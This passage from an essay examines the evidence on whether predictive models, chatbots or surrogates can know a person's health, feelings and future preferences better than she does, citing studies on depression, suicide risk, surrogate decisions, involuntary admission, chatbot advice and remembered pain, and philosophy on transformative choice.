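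The other study that Zhu and colleagues discuss, by Quer and colleagues, combined reported symptoms with watch data from 54 people who had tested positive and 279 who had tested negative. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random infected person gets a higher risk score than a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula that used only reported symptoms had an AUC of 0.71, and one that also used watch data had an AUC of 0.80. With so few infections the margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that the watch adds to what people notice. The symptom score also differs from a person's own estimate, since she may know of an exposure that the symptom list leaves out.

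### What people know about their health that tests miss

Other evidence favours the person. In long-term health studies, researchers often ask people how good their health is in general and then record who dies. *Self-reported health as a predictor of mortality* reports a 25-year follow-up in which people who rated their health worse were more likely to die, even after the researchers controlled for more objective measures of health. The link weakened over time but lasted the whole period. Reinwarth, Wicke and colleagues (2023), in *Self-rated physical health predicts mortality in aging persons beyond objective health risks*, found the same pattern in older people. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death in men and the third strongest in women, according to *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality*.

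A person's own answer isn't always the better predictor. *Self-rated health and objective health status as predictors of all-cause mortality* followed 1,008 people from the age of 70. Poor self-rated health was the stronger predictor of death over the first five and ten years, but after adjustment for other factors, objective health predicted slightly better over all periods. A self-rating can still be useful when it is the weaker predictor, for the same reason that voters' forecasts improved on their records.

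Nobody is sure why people's ratings of their own health predict what happens to them. People may know about family illnesses, habits or symptoms they never mentioned to a doctor, which would be knowledge in the ordinary sense. But *Relationship of Self-Rated Health with Fatal and Non-Fatal Outcomes in Cardiovascular Disease* raises another possibility, that the rating reflects personal characteristics that themselves affect future health. If hopeful people take better care of themselves, a good rating would predict a long life without showing that they had detected anything about their bodies. Either way, a model that uses only sensor data and test results probably leaves out information that one question could supply.

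### Depression in posts and in records

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used medical records to identify patients with depression. Patients in the emergency department of an American hospital agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records, and 114 of them had a diagnosis of depression. For each of these, the researchers chose five patients without the diagnosis and compared what all six had written before the depressed patient was first diagnosed. A statistical model based on their words had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for demographics alone. In a smaller group with enough posts, the AUC was 0.72 for the last six months before the diagnosis and 0.62 for a period that ended three months before it.

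A diagnosis date is the day somebody entered a code in a medical record, and the patient may have suspected depression well before then. So this result doesn't show that a computer can detect depression three months before the patient knows about it. Suppose the accountant starts sleeping badly in March, suspects in May that she is depressed, and sees a doctor in October. If a model flags her posts in July, it does so three months before her diagnosis but two months after she first suspected she was depressed.

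Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may record depression late, and that a diagnosis code can simply reflect a patient's own account of past depression, in which case the diagnosis came from the patient. Of the 176 patients with a diagnosis and any Facebook posts, 49 had posted nothing before the diagnosis was recorded, so their posts could not have predicted it. The researchers also removed 36 people from the comparison group because they had prescriptions for antidepressants but no code for depression. Some may have taken the drugs for something else, but others probably had depression and knew it.

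The posts suggest that many patients knew how they felt. Those who later received a diagnosis used words such as "tears", "alone" and "tired" more often. A woman who writes that she is crying is aware of it, though she may not know that a doctor would call her condition depression. The model may have identified the illness before some patients did, but the study gives no evidence that it recognized their feelings before they did.

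The researchers also compared their model with screening questionnaires, in which people spend a few minutes answering questions about themselves. The model used years of Facebook posts and was about as accurate as the questionnaires when checked against medical records. The comparison is only rough, because the questionnaire figures came from another study, of elderly people, while the Facebook patients were about 30 on average.

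*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* has a similar problem. Algorithms distinguished psychiatric patients from healthy volunteers by their Facebook activity more than a year before the patients were first hospitalized, but people can know they are ill long before they go into hospital.

Newer work with language models has mostly used words that people produce when researchers ask about their lives or moods. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, people describe their state in their own words and a model rates the answers, much as models rated spoken diaries in the study by Ringwald and colleagues. These methods may give clinicians a quicker or richer measure than a questionnaire. They don't test whether a model notices a low mood before the person does, because the person has just described it. Researchers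 also usually judge the model's accuracy against the person's own report, so they can't show that the model is more accurate than that report.

### Bodily states and states of mind

Depression is more like the anger in Harari's example than like an irregular pulse. Clinicians diagnose it largely from what the patient says about her mood, sleep and interest in things, and sometimes from what relatives have seen. A model trained on such diagnoses learns to predict what the clinician will conclude. If the model's prediction conflicts with the patient's account of how she feels, no further test can settle which is right.

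The model could still be right where she is wrong about observable symptoms, such as how much she sleeps or whether she goes out less than she did last year. It could also predict what a clinician would conclude better than she could. To test that, researchers could ask the accountant each week for the probability that a clinician who interviewed her that week would diagnose depression, and seal the model's probability for the same question. They would then arrange interviews for everyone in the study, including people who feel well and would never have made an appointment. The clinicians would see neither forecast. The accountant's weekly answers would also show when she first suspected something, which medical records don't show.

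### Forecasts of self-harm

Research on suicide risk contains some of the few direct comparisons between patients' own forecasts and another source. *Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth* notes that most people who die by suicide had denied any such intention to health workers, which gives researchers in this field a particular reason to look beyond what patients say.

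The American psychologist Matthew Nock and his colleagues adapted an implicit test to measure, without asking directly, how strongly a person associates herself with death. They reported in 2010 that the test improved the prediction of later suicide attempts beyond patients' and clinicians' own predictions. But in 2011 Peterson, Skeem and Manchak reported that patients predicted well whether they would harm themselves. The two results are compatible, since a patient's forecast can be good and still miss something that a test detects.

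Later work supports the implicit test only cautiously. *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* cites a systematic review that found the test's predictive power adequate, but based on a small number of studies. It is also unclear whether such tests add much to risk factors that clinicians already know, such as childhood trauma and a lack of social support.

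A denial is also weak evidence that a patient doesn't know her own mind. She may fear what will happen if she says yes, or her intention may form after the conversation. The wording of the question matters too. In *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, a study of how clinicians in emergency departments ask such questions, 12 of 19 questions about the future invited patients to confirm that they would be safe. Patients hesitated, and one replied, "I'd like to say no", before adding that he couldn't guarantee it. His uncertainty may be the most accurate part of that answer, but a yes-or-no record would lose it, as it did with the hesitant voters.

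Care also makes the forecasts hard to score. If a patient says she doesn't feel safe, clinicians will try to help her, and when they succeed, her forecast looks wrong. A model's warnings can look wrong for the same reason when clinicians act on them. Researchers can't withhold help for the sake of the comparison, so they must record what care each patient received after the forecasts and allow for it when they compare the patient's forecasts with the model's.

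## Follow-up studies of choices people later endorse or regret

The claim can also mean that a model knows which choice a person will be glad she made. The test is then whether she later endorses or regrets the choice. Doctors have argued about such judgments for decades, because they and patients' families sometimes have to decide for someone who can't, or who has made a decision that seems badly wrong to them.

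### Relatives who choose for a patient

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a close relative, or someone the patient named in advance, what she would have wanted. Many of these patients never recover enough to say whether this surrogate was right, so researchers test surrogates on imagined illnesses instead. They ask a patient who can still speak which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

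The evidence on whether talking with patients helps surrogates predict their wishes is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were clearly more accurate, and another in which listening to the patient talk about her values improved surrogates' predictions. Across the studies in that review, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

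Surrogates may also owe much of their accuracy to the base rate. A study of imagined strokes with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who predicted "yes" for everybody would have done slightly better. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

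kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates said yes so often that they would agree 95.1% of the time by chance, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18. Kappa was even lower on the other three questions, down to −0.02.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates who had known the patients for years with a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule takes no account of who the patient is. It predicts that she will want life-saving treatment if it gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. The comparison favoured the rule somewhat, because the researchers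 left out scenarios it didn't cover, which were probably the harder ones.

The surrogate and the rule could have been right about different patients, though. A daughter might know that her mother would refuse a ventilator for religious reasons, which the rule would miss, but be wrong about something the rule gets right. The researchers had only overall percentages from earlier studies, so they couldn't test whether combining the two would beat using either alone.

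### Predictors of patients' wishes

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of the rule, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they would survey many people about their background, values and treatment wishes, and use the patterns to estimate what an unconscious patient would probably choose. Critics objected that a decision about one patient should reflect her own values, not the statistics of people of her age, race or income. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on material from the patient's life, such as her social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized version too and proposes a different AI-based predictor.

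The personalized predictor is the closest thing in medicine to a model that knows the patient, but it is still a proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, its proposers' April 2026 defence of the idea, describes what it would do "if realized". *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, from June 2026, states that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. The study by Peng and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since digital twins given 500 of a person's answers were barely more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts. A patient's posts may be even less informative than those answers about whether the patient would want a ventilator.

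A test of any such predictor would also need a better criterion than whether it matches what patients said when they were well. According to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways nobody could foresee. A model that perfectly reproduced a patient's earlier wishes could therefore still choose something she wouldn't endorse once ill.

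When relatives make decisions for a patient, researchers can usually collect only the relatives' later judgment of those decisions. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, Gong, Sui and colleagues (2026) enrolled 336 relatives of intensive care patients in Hangzhou, China. They built models to predict which relatives would strongly regret their decisions six months later, using information such as anxiety, depression and trust in doctors. To show that it knew the relatives better than they knew themselves, such a model would still have to predict each relative's regret more accurately than the relative did.

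### Patients admitted against their will

One justification for compulsory psychiatric admission, nicknamed the "thank you" theory, is that patients who refuse hospital will later be grateful that somebody overruled them. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* tested this theory in the 1990s at two American hospitals. Interviewers asked 433 patients within two days of admission whether they needed to be in hospital, and managed to ask 62% again some weeks after they went home.

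Of the 64 re-interviewed patients who had said they didn't need hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds. If patients had been answering inconsistently, about as many should have moved in each direction, so the shift was probably real.

The 52% gives only weak support to the "thank you" theory, because the group included people who had entered hospital voluntarily while saying they didn't need to. Among patients admitted against their will, 61% still believed they hadn't needed it. Patients also reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, and even those who had changed their minds showed little sign of gratitude.

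A larger study in England found less approval. Researchers identified 1,570 people detained at 22 hospitals, mostly on admission, and interviewed half of them at the start. A year later they re-interviewed 396 and asked them to rate how right the admission had been from 0 to 10. 40% gave a rating above the midpoint, so the other 60% includes people who were neutral. Patients who had been more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of the admission a year later.

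The 396 people re-interviewed are only a quarter of those the hospitals detained. The real share who approved of their admission could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone else thought it was wrong, to 85%, if everyone else thought it was right. Neither extreme is likely. Missing interviews probably matter more for measuring what people think of a decision than for measuring most facts, because someone who resents the hospital has an obvious reason to refuse an interview about it.

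Approval also differs widely between places. In a study of 11 European countries, the share of patients who thought their admission was right three months later ranged from 46% in one country to 86% in another. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten countries, reports 62.6% approval among 1,353 patients after three months. Approval was 57.7% among patients whom staff had medicated by force and 64.6% among the rest. The patients medicated by force may have been more ill, so the medication isn't necessarily the cause of the difference. Patients' views of their admission also partly reflect the care they received, so a doctor could be right that someone needed help and the patient could still disapprove because the help was bad.

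These studies show that people sometimes later reject their own refusal. They don't show that doctors knew better than patients, because nobody asked similar patients who refused and went home, some of whom may have been just as glad that no one overruled them.

### After a chatbot's advice

People often do what a chatbot recommends, or say that they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial recruited 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model could also see their personal details and questionnaire answers.

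Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The rate was 77.7% when the model had the personal details and 73.6% when it did not. Among people with very severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Following the advice did not lead to a lasting benefit. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups scored about the same. In both groups, participants who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, and rated its effect on them about one point higher on a five-point scale. A company that surveyed only the people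 who took its chatbot's advice would therefore get favorable answers whatever the advice was about.

The researchers randomly assigned the conversations, but not whether people followed the advice. Someone who is ready to change her life may be both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better, with or without a chatbot. Whether people followed the advice was also self-reported. And the researchers did not record what participants would have done without the conversation, so the 75.6% includes people who already planned to do what the chatbot advised. If the accountant plans to ask for a raise and GPT-4o suggests it, she counts as having followed its advice, even though it told her nothing she didn't already know.

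The results for personal details are more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned which people's chatbots had them. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had these details scored slightly higher on wellbeing than people whose chatbot didn't, by 0.05 (95% range 0.01 to 0.08). This is some evidence that knowing about a user makes a chatbot's advice a little better for her, or at least easier to hear. But people who got personalized advice did no better than people who talked about hobbies.

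The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and one conversation is very little compared with the months of conversations a chatbot can now store. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-term study of personalized models, cites newer evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly. When researchers varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, participants rarely adopted badly justified advice.

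### What people click on and what they want

Social media feeds offer a different kind of evidence, because their algorithms are built to predict behaviour and users can say whether they like the result. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X). At the time, its algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or by lingering for two minutes. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether she wanted to see others like it.

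Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the plain chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm could hold people's attention with political tweets they said they wanted less, so success at predicting their behaviour did not ensure success at predicting what they would endorse.

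Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty in their survey. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's feed. Most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the opposing camp and attacks on the user's own camp, while attacks on the opposing camp stayed about as common. The simulated feed was bound to score well on what users said they wanted, because the researchers built it from those answers. They described this part as exploratory, and nobody used the feed, so it isn't known whether people would have endorsed it after a month.

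People's stated wishes may also be too flattering. A user who says she wants fewer angry tweets may be giving the respectable answer, as did the voters who promised to vote. The feeds show a conflict between what she says in a survey and what she engages with, but it takes a further argument to show that the survey answer represents her better.

### Favouring what one chose

People tend to favour what they have already chosen, so even a high rate of endorsement is weak evidence of good advice. Psychologists have studied this tendency for more than 50 years with an experiment called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is that people justify their choices to themselves.

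It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early experiment with books in which the effect was as strong after half an hour as it was immediately. In another, people who chose between jobs liked their chosen job less after four minutes and favoured it after 15 minutes, but after 90 minutes the difference had disappeared.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen raised a statistical objection to all such experiments: ratings can shift in this way even if nobody's preferences change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviews the objection. Suppose the accountant rates two job offers 6 out of 10, but her ratings contain some noise, and she really likes one offer at 7 and the other at 5. When she has to choose, she takes the one she likes more, which reveals a preference that her first ratings didn't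 show. When she rates both again, the noise is as likely to push her answers up as down, so on average she gives the chosen offer a 7 and the rejected one a 5. The gap has grown from zero to two points, although her preferences haven't changed.

The artefact can be large. Suppose that, among pairs of options which people rated equally, the real difference in liking follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of *s*, and people always choose the one they really prefer. Then:

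average gap in the second ratings ≈ 0.8 × *s*

To measure how much choosing changes people's ratings, researchers need a second group that rates everything twice before choosing. Choosing can't have caused any gap in that group's ratings, so only the extra gap in the group that chooses between ratings counts as real change. Izuma and Murayama complain that researchers kept publishing studies that didn't address this problem.

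Both explanations are a problem for the claim that a model knows better. If choosing does change preferences, the accountant will come to like the job she took, whoever recommended it. If it doesn't, she likes the job because she was able to pick the one she preferred, which is evidence that she knows herself. The same two explanations fit a finding in the American hospital study. Among patients who said they didn't need hospital, those who had entered voluntarily were more likely to say later that they had needed it. They may have been justifying their choice to themselves, or they may have half believed from the start that they needed help, and signing the form was better evidence of that than what they said.

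### Testing only the disagreements

Follow-up studies can avoid this problem by including only decisions on which the person and the model disagree. If they agree, she makes the same choice whichever of them she follows, so her later verdict can't show who knew better. For each disagreement, researchers can draw lots to decide whose choice she follows, and later compare the verdicts on the two groups of decisions.

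In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people have to decide whether to accept a job offer. Each person writes down what they would do before seeing any output from the model, and the model separately predicts which option they will endorse. The two choices match in 800 cases. In the other 200, a random draw assigns 100 people to their own choice and 100 to the model's. A year later, everyone is asked whether the decision was right.

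| | People | Endorse if they follow their own choice | Endorse if they follow the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model agree | 800 | 85% | 85% |
| Person and model disagree | 200 | 62% | 54% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The bottom row shows the estimated results if all 1,000 people made their own choice, or if all of them followed the model. A company whose users always followed its model's recommendations could truthfully report that 79% of them were glad they did. But when the model recommended something other than what people would have chosen themselves, those who followed it were less often glad than those who made their own choice.

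Even this result would be inconclusive. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 8-point difference runs from about 22 points in the person's favour to about 6 in the model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points, researchers would need about 600 people in each group. If people and models disagree in one case out of five, researchers would have to recruit around 6,000 people to find enough disagreements. The better the model predicts people's choices, the rarer disagreements become and the larger the study has to be.

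The American hospital study is like half of such a trial. The 64 patients who said they didn't need hospital were all admitted anyway, so they resemble the group that follows the other party's choice. The study lacks a group of similar patients who went home. If 52% of the admitted patients later endorse being in hospital, the doctors look better than the patients only if fewer than 52% of a group that went home would endorse having stayed out. Deciding admission by lot would hardly be ethical for someone in danger, but it might be for borderline cases, where doctors themselves disagree.

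The model could still outperform the person through general knowledge alone, if it recommends accepting to nearly everyone and most people are glad they accepted. To rule that out, the researcher also records what a model with no personal data would recommend. The informative cases are those in which this generic recommendation matches the person's choice and the personalized model's differs. If she later prefers the personalized model's choice in these cases, her data probably gave the model useful information that neither her own judgment nor common experience supplied.

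In practice, people won't always do what the draw says. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people assigned to the model's choice take it, and that 10 of the 100 assigned to their own choice switch to the model's anyway. Researchers should still compare the groups as the draw made them, because people who ignore the draw may differ from those who obey it. They can then correct for the switching:

effect of following the model = difference in endorsement ÷ difference in the share who made the model's choice

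In the example, the corrected estimate is −8 points ÷ 0.60, or about −13 points, and it applies to the people whose decision depended on the draw. The correction works only if the draw affects verdicts solely by changing what people choose. That may be false if people approve of a choice because a trusted adviser recommended it, or resent it because somebody imposed it on them. Telling participants that a lottery will pick one of the two options, without saying which one the model prefers, removes the first influence but not the second.

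Nearly all participants must also give their verdicts, so a study that loses three-quarters of them, as the English one did, would be of little use even if it randomized carefully. The chatbot trial shows that high retention is possible over a short period, since about 95% of its participants came back. Few people would let a lottery decide whether they take a job, and those who would are probably close to indifferent, unlike people who firmly want something the model advises against. Researchers could start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which evening course to try or what a news feed shows for a month.

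## Which later verdict should count

The researchers draw lots to decide whether a person follows her own choice or the model's, but they must also decide what to ask her afterwards and when. These decisions can determine whether the person or the model is judged the better chooser.

Suppose the accountant's firm offers her a post in Lisbon. She thinks she would do better to stay at home, while the model predicts that she will be glad if she goes. She agrees to draw lots and ends up in Lisbon. Researchers could judge the move by at least four verdicts:

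- her feelings moment by moment, which she rates on her phone from 0 to 10 several times a day
- her memory a year later, when she rates the time since the move as a whole
- her judgment in old age, when she says whether going was right
- the judgment she would make if she were fully informed and knew accurately what both lives would have been like

These can easily disagree. Say she is lonely for eight months and her ratings average 4, then she makes friends and they average 8 for the last four. Her average for the year is 5.3. Researchers would have to estimate what it would have been at home from similar people who stayed. If they estimate 6, her own choice to stay was better. But when she looks back after a year, she remembers the recent months most vividly and gives the whole year a 7, so by that rating the model was right. At 80 she may think mostly of the time she missed with her parents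 and wish she had stayed.

The date matters even when the verdict stays the same. If her ratings continue at 8, her average since the move reaches 6 after 16 months and 6.7 after 24. Judged by her moment-by-moment feelings, she beats the model in a study that ends after 12 months but loses to it in one that ends after 24.

### Felt pain and remembered pain

The best evidence that the first two verdicts differ comes from research on pain by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed slightly. Nearly 70% chose to repeat the longer trial, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013).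 The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and half a minute more, so adding up the pain moment by moment can't justify that choice. Some participants thought the longer trial had taken less time.

People neglect duration outside the laboratory too. In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman reported on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a flexible camera, and 133 having a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. Patients' later judgments of their total pain were strongly related to how much pain they felt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, but patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

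Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a gentler ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital to a standard colonoscopy or one extended by up to three minutes, during which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum. This is uncomfortable but less painful than what comes before. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage, and nobody told patients their group. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during the procedure, then judged it as a whole once the drugs had worn off.

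| | Standard procedure | Extra ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients with the extra ending remembered about 10% less discomfort, although the two groups felt practically the same total pain. In the table, average pain multiplied by length comes to about 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the longer one. The extra minutes must have added to each patient's own total, but chance differences between the groups were large enough to hide the increase. The trial therefore shows that patients can remember less discomfort even when their total pain is no lower.

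Patients also remembered fairly well how bad the experience had been, but almost completely ignored how long it had lasted. Remembered discomfort correlated .56 with average pain, .44 with the worst moment, .33 with the last three minutes and .10 with length.

The return rates are weaker evidence. The difference between 48% and 53% could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. Not every patient needed a second colonoscopy, so a patient who stayed away may have been healthy.

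The strongest argument for feelings is that they are what the year in Lisbon was like. The accountant was lonely for eight months, whether or not she gives those months much weight later. In Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds*, Kahneman calls confusing experience with the memory of it "a compelling cognitive illusion". The philosopher Krister Bykvist takes a related position in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He counts how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and treats how she would have felt about it without ever leading it as irrelevant.

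There is also a good case for memory, because people act on it. Among the colonoscopy patients, 45% of those who ranked the procedure the worst of the eight experiences came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the best. The accountant will rely on her memory when she decides whether to extend her contract, and she will live with that memory much longer than the year lasted. The question "how do you feel right now?" is narrow, since she might feel tired and homesick on most days and still think, correctly, that she was learning a great deal.

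The experiments lasted minutes, and no one has shown that people remember a year abroad by the same rule. A year has landmarks such as a birthday or a promotion, so she may well judge its length better than patients judge a procedure's.

### The whole life, seen from the end

*Well-Being and Time*, by the philosopher David Velleman, gives the best argument for waiting until old age. Velleman compares a life that starts badly and gets steadily better with one that contains the same good and bad moments in reverse order. Most people would prefer the first. He concludes that the value of a period depends on its place in the whole story, and a person can see the whole story only near its end. Eight lonely months in Lisbon might turn out to be how she learned to live on her own, or the beginning of a long estrangement from her family.

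On this view, giving extra weight to an ending is not always a mistake. This does little to justify the colonoscopy patients' judgement, because the extra minutes achieved nothing except a better memory. But a tester who dismissed every memory that differs from the sum of its moments would be assuming, without argument, that the order of those moments doesn't matter.

Asking people for their verdict in old age has practical drawbacks. The accountant would answer 40 years later, when she would have forgotten most of the details and some of the other participants would have died. Her values may also have changed by then, partly because of the move.

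### Choices that change the judge

The American philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent with *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences both teach a person something she could not have learned without them and change what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child, and another is becoming a vampire. Before such a choice, a person can't work out how good the outcome will be for her by imagining it, because she does not yet have the experience or the preferences she will judge it by.

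Moving abroad is usually a milder change, and some people come back with the same values they left with. But if Paul's description fits the accountant, her self-forecast is likely to be poor even if she knows her present self perfectly, because the later self who gives the verdict will have different priorities.

Other people's reports can help with the first difficulty. A woman who hears from 50 colleagues that they enjoyed their time in Lisbon can forecast reasonably well how she would rate it, as the speed-daters could after one stranger's report. The reports don't solve the second difficulty, because they come from people whom the move has already changed. She can use them to predict what she would probably say afterwards, but she may not want to become a person who would say it.

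In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, proposes taking both sets of values into account. In one of his examples, a woman has to choose between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She knows that people's values tend to shift towards those of their profession, so each career would make her more inclined to approve of it. Pettigrew's solution is to score each option by a weighted average of how the person's past, present and future selves would value it. With only two selves, this is:

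value of an option = (1 − *w*) × value to the present self + *w* × value to the later self

Suppose the accountant cares about living near her family and about independence. She now gives family 70% of the weight and independence 30%, but a few years in Lisbon would reverse those weights. On a scale from 0 to 10, Lisbon scores 3 for family and 9 for independence, and home scores 7 and 4.

| | By her present values | By the values she would have after Lisbon |
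|---|---|---|
| Going to Lisbon | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Staying at home | 6.1 | 4.9 |

She will be glad if she goes, and also if she stays, because staying leaves her values unchanged. When *w* is one half, going scores 6.0 and staying 6.1. When the later self gets two-thirds of the weight, going scores higher, at 6.4. Pettigrew does not claim that reason alone fixes a single correct set of weights, so two careful testers could reach opposite results from the same facts. The sum also works only if a 6 means the same to her before and after the move, which is hard to check.

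A tester could object that the later self knows more, so her verdict should prevail. This objection is good when the move has taught her something, such as how she copes with living alone, but poor when she has only come to care about different things.

### Why gladness can mislead

Even an old woman with an excellent memory and stable values might give a verdict that is weak evidence about whether she chose well. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when it makes sense to argue from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". It clearly does in some cases. If Harman works on a philosophy paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice.

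Harman's main counterexample is a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. If she has it, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. This later preference is reasonable and doesn't depend on any false belief. Yet Harman thinks the girl should wait, and that she would be wrong to treat her future gladness as a reason for going ahead. Her gladness will come from love for a particular child, and she has no such love when she decides.

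Harman contrasts this with belief. If someone knows that she will later believe something on better evidence, she has good reason to believe it now, because the truth will not have changed. But her reasonable preferences do change, because she comes to love new people and becomes a different person herself.

The accountant could find herself in a similar position. If she goes to Lisbon, marries a man she meets there and has a daughter, she will say at 80 that going was right, because she can't wish her daughter away. If she had stayed, she might have had another family and been just as sure that staying was right. In a trial that assigned the choice by lot, nearly everyone in both groups might then endorse the choice they were given, regardless of which choice was wiser.

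Asking how glad people are does not solve the problem, as Harman shows with the case of Mary, a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. Mary should not have a fifth child, because it would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But if she had one, she would be intensely glad of the child, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly satisfied that she had been sensible.

Harman holds that being glad afterwards is typically evidence that a choice was right, but that particular facts can defeat this evidence. For example, the gladness may rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Her examples do not undermine the stronger evidence of a pattern in which a person would be glad if she went and sorry if she stayed, although Harman doubts that even this is always decisive. A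 trial that assigns people by lot can look for that pattern across people, which is an advantage over the follow-up studies that asked only those who had taken one path.

The tester can also ask: "Leaving aside the people you met because of the job, would you advise someone in the position you were in then to accept it?" This separates the accountant's view of the job from her love for her daughter, though probably not completely.

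### The verdict of a fully informed self

The fourth verdict is meant to correct the errors of the other three. Loeb (1995) gives a simple example of how information improves a desire. He wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. The American philosopher Peter Railton had stated the idea in general form in 1986. As Loeb quotes him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". For the accountant, the question is what she would advise herself to do if she knew exactly how each life would feel and made no mistakes in reasoning about them.

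Nobody can interview this version of her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the idea is unworkable in principle. His argument starts from the claim that a person can learn some things about a life only by living it. An ideal judge would therefore have to live both lives, and *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out the two ways she might do so:

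- She lives the lives one after the other. But if she has already spent 40 years in Lisbon, she can't experience life at home as a woman who never left, so the second life is no longer the one she is supposed to judge.
- She forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. But her judgments at different stages may conflict, and nothing determines which of them is the fully informed one.

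A deeper worry is that unlimited information would leave her unable to judge at all. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), writes that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

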